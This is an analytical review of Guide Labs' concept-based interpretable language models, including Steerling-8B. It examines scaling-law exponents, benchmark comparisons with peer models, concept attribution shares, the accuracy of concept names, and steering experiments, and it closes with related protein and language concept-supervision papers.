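The June 2026 post announcing *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says that the models with and without concepts have the same slope and a small constant gap. The exponents don't support this, since the intervals within each pair don't overlap. The technical report more carefully describes a small, fixed shift in the exponents, but such a shift produces a gap in loss that changes with compute.

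Suppose that at 10¹⁹ FLOPs an autoregressive baseline has a loss of 3.00 and the concept model has a loss of 3.20, which is 6.7% higher. If the two models had equal exponents, this percentage gap would stay the same at every compute budget. With the fitted exponents, it would shrink to 4.2% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 1.9% at 10²¹, and by 10²² the concept model would have a slightly lower loss. For the diffusion pair, the ratio of the concept model's loss to the baseline's falls faster, by about 4% with every tenfold increase in compute.

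This is better than a constant penalty, but the trend is unlikely to continue. The concept list is the same size for every backbone, which puts the smallest models at a disadvantage. By Guide Labs' formula, the module needs almost twice as much computation per token as the smallest backbone, but adds only about 4% to the largest backbone's computation. The concept models improve unusually fast as the module's relative computation shrinks, and Guide Labs itself expects the fitted exponents to be too steep.

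The predicted limits point to the same problem. Taken literally, they mean that a concept module would eventually make text much more predictable, by about 0.7 nats (the unit of loss used here) for each pair, and there is no obvious reason why it should. The intervals are also very wide, from about 0.5 to 1.6 for the autoregressive concept models.

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs trained with 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, provides a check at a much larger scale. The simple power law predicted a loss of 2.25 and the more flexible formula predicted 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, so the steep trend did flatten. The flexible formula's error of 0.11 nats is fairly small for such a long extrapolation, but it means the model's perplexity was about 12% higher than predicted. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. This check compares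 a concept model with the curve for smaller concept models, so it doesn't measure the gap to a baseline.

The compute budgets in the table span a factor of 17 without concepts and 31 with them, though Guide Labs describes the whole experiment as covering three orders of magnitude. The two ranges overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰, so the evidence against a growing penalty is reasonable within that overlap but weak beyond it. It is also hard to say how small the gap is, because the technical report plots the losses at each budget without listing them.

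The autoregressive pair is probably more reliable, because a diffusion model's loss has to be estimated. Changing the estimator moved the baseline diffusion family's exponent between −0.039 and −0.071, a wider range than the shift from adding concepts. Guide Labs used the same estimator for both diffusion families, which makes the comparison fair, but the size of the shift may depend on which estimator was used.

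### Steerling-8B against its peers

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and the concept module makes up about 4% of its parameters. Guide Labs compared it with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The last column below shows the average without GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average, 7 benchmarks | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
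|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

The six peers have a mean score of 57.8. Steerling-8B scored about 11% below that, close to the 10% that Guide Labs states. This is a respectable result for a model trained with less compute, but the gap to individual models varies a lot. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B with about twice the compute.

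This comparison is much weaker evidence of how much concepts reduce accuracy than the matched families are, because the peers also differ in their training data and methods. Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, and its score on that benchmark rose from 14.0 to 44.4 in a later training stage with more mathematics. Guide Labs also made the model worse by masking too much of the text late in the main run. Training on 10 billion more tokens, with less masking and a better data mixture, raised its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 29.8% to 41.6%. Without an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way but without a concept module, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the concepts.

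The gap was larger after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, it averaged 33.6, about 26% below the mean of 45.4 for five comparable instruction-trained models. The models also differed in their fine-tuning, so this comparison is no better at isolating the effect of concepts.

### How much comes from the labelled concepts?

For each predicted token, Guide Labs adds up the absolute values of the known, unknown and residual contributions to the logit, then calculates the share that comes from the known and unknown contributions. This share was 85% after the main training run, 88% after the later stage and 89% after instruction training.

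That figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, and Guide Labs doesn't report their shares separately. In the recipe example, the combined share for "simmer" is 95%, and labelled concepts account for 82 percentage points of it. In Steerling-8B, the unlabelled concepts probably matter a good deal, because the reconstruction loss trains them to represent everything the labels leave out. In a smaller model, compressing only the unlabelled concepts' vectors lowered the combined share from about 90% to 80%.

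Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names these unlabelled concepts after training, based on the tokens they promote. Some are easy to recognise, such as British spellings and words for "you" in six languages. Unlabelled concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 on an automatic measure of coherence, and labelled ones mostly scored 0.35 to 0.45, though the two groups overlapped considerably. Unlabelled concepts can be useful for studying the model, but nothing during training tied them to the names they later received.

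The combined share can also understate the residual's influence. If the known part adds 10 to a logit, the unknown part subtracts 8 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 18/19, or 95%, but the residual supplies a third of the final logit of 3. The choice between two tokens also depends on the difference between their logits. In the recipe example, the residual makes up only 5% of the total for "simmer", but it reduces that word's lead over "boil" from 2.0 to 1.4.

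A sceptical forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic objection. Guide Labs trained the model's concept activations to match labels, so the model might look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this training "the most forbidden technique", a name for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it.

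The contributions to each logit are exact by construction. If a user changes a concept's activation and keeps everything else fixed, the logits change by exactly the amount the formula gives. This answers the objection for the last step of the computation. But the sum would be just as exact with random vectors in place of the learned ones, because the residual always makes up the difference. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges that exact contributions don't guarantee correct names. A concept called "sports" could also carry information about gender, which would be leakage, and its numerical contribution would still be correct.

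The accuracy of the names therefore needs a separate check. Guide Labs had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name matched the tokens its vector promotes most, and Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 before instruction training. The main training run doesn't directly reward this match, so the score is fairly good evidence that many vectors represent roughly the concepts they are named for.

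Good text prediction doesn't require the match, however. During training, Guide Labs sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones, a technique called teacher forcing. In a smaller model, it compared reducing the replacement rate to 50% with reducing it to zero. The model's capabilities were the same, but the average rating for the names was about 3.7 when the rate fell to 50% and 2.6 when it fell to zero. As with the image models, a developer who looked only at task performance would have missed the difference.

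Steering experiments test more directly whether the vectors have the named effect. Guide Labs added a concept's vector to the hidden states while the model was writing, and a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for its quality. After the main training run, the results for 72 concepts were:

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
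| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 |

The vectors clearly pushed the text towards the named concepts, though with some loss of quality. Steering worked poorly for less common concepts, with roughly a third never activating at any strength. The later training stage included practice in responding to added vectors, after which the scores rose to 1.25 for concept and 1.06 for quality. In a matched test, this practice left benchmark scores almost unchanged. These experiments show the effect of adding a concept, which is useful for control, but not how much the model relied on that concept in its ordinary predictions.

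Measures of concept quality generally improve with scale. According to Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), larger models were better at detecting labelled concepts and keeping them separate from unlabelled ones, while more training data brought the concept vectors closer to their names. The best way to split a compute budget between model size and data therefore depends on which property a developer cares about, and may differ from the split that gives the best text prediction.

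### Other language and protein models

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes models of 24 million to 3 billion parameters that fill in missing parts of protein sequences and have a layer in which each unit corresponds to a concept. Their perplexity and performance on downstream tasks were comparable to those of ordinary protein models, and changing a concept value shifted the intended property three times as much as the baseline methods did. Proteins are an easier case in some ways, because they consist mainly of 20 kinds of amino acid and researchers can test many of their properties in a laboratory.

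Two papers from 2026 added concept supervision to existing language models and compared it with further training on next-token prediction alone. In both, the models trained with concept supervision did worse on text as a whole but better on the words the supervision targeted.

*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) varied the weight on the concept loss. At higher weights, several model families had overall perplexity one to two points higher on text like the training data than with next-token training alone. This was about the same as their perplexity before the extra training. Perplexity on content words fell by much more than overall perplexity rose. Similarity scores for pairs of sentences also matched human judgments more closely in the concept-trained models than in models trained to give extra weight to particular tokens.

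*Conceptizer* (2026) found a similar pattern with three random seeds per model. Its method had the lowest perplexity at the positions the concept loss targets, but next-token training had the lowest perplexity over all tokens. Next-token training lowered the overall perplexity of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 21.12 to 17.85. From 17.85, a rise of one to two perplexity points would add about 0.05 to 0.11 nats to the loss.
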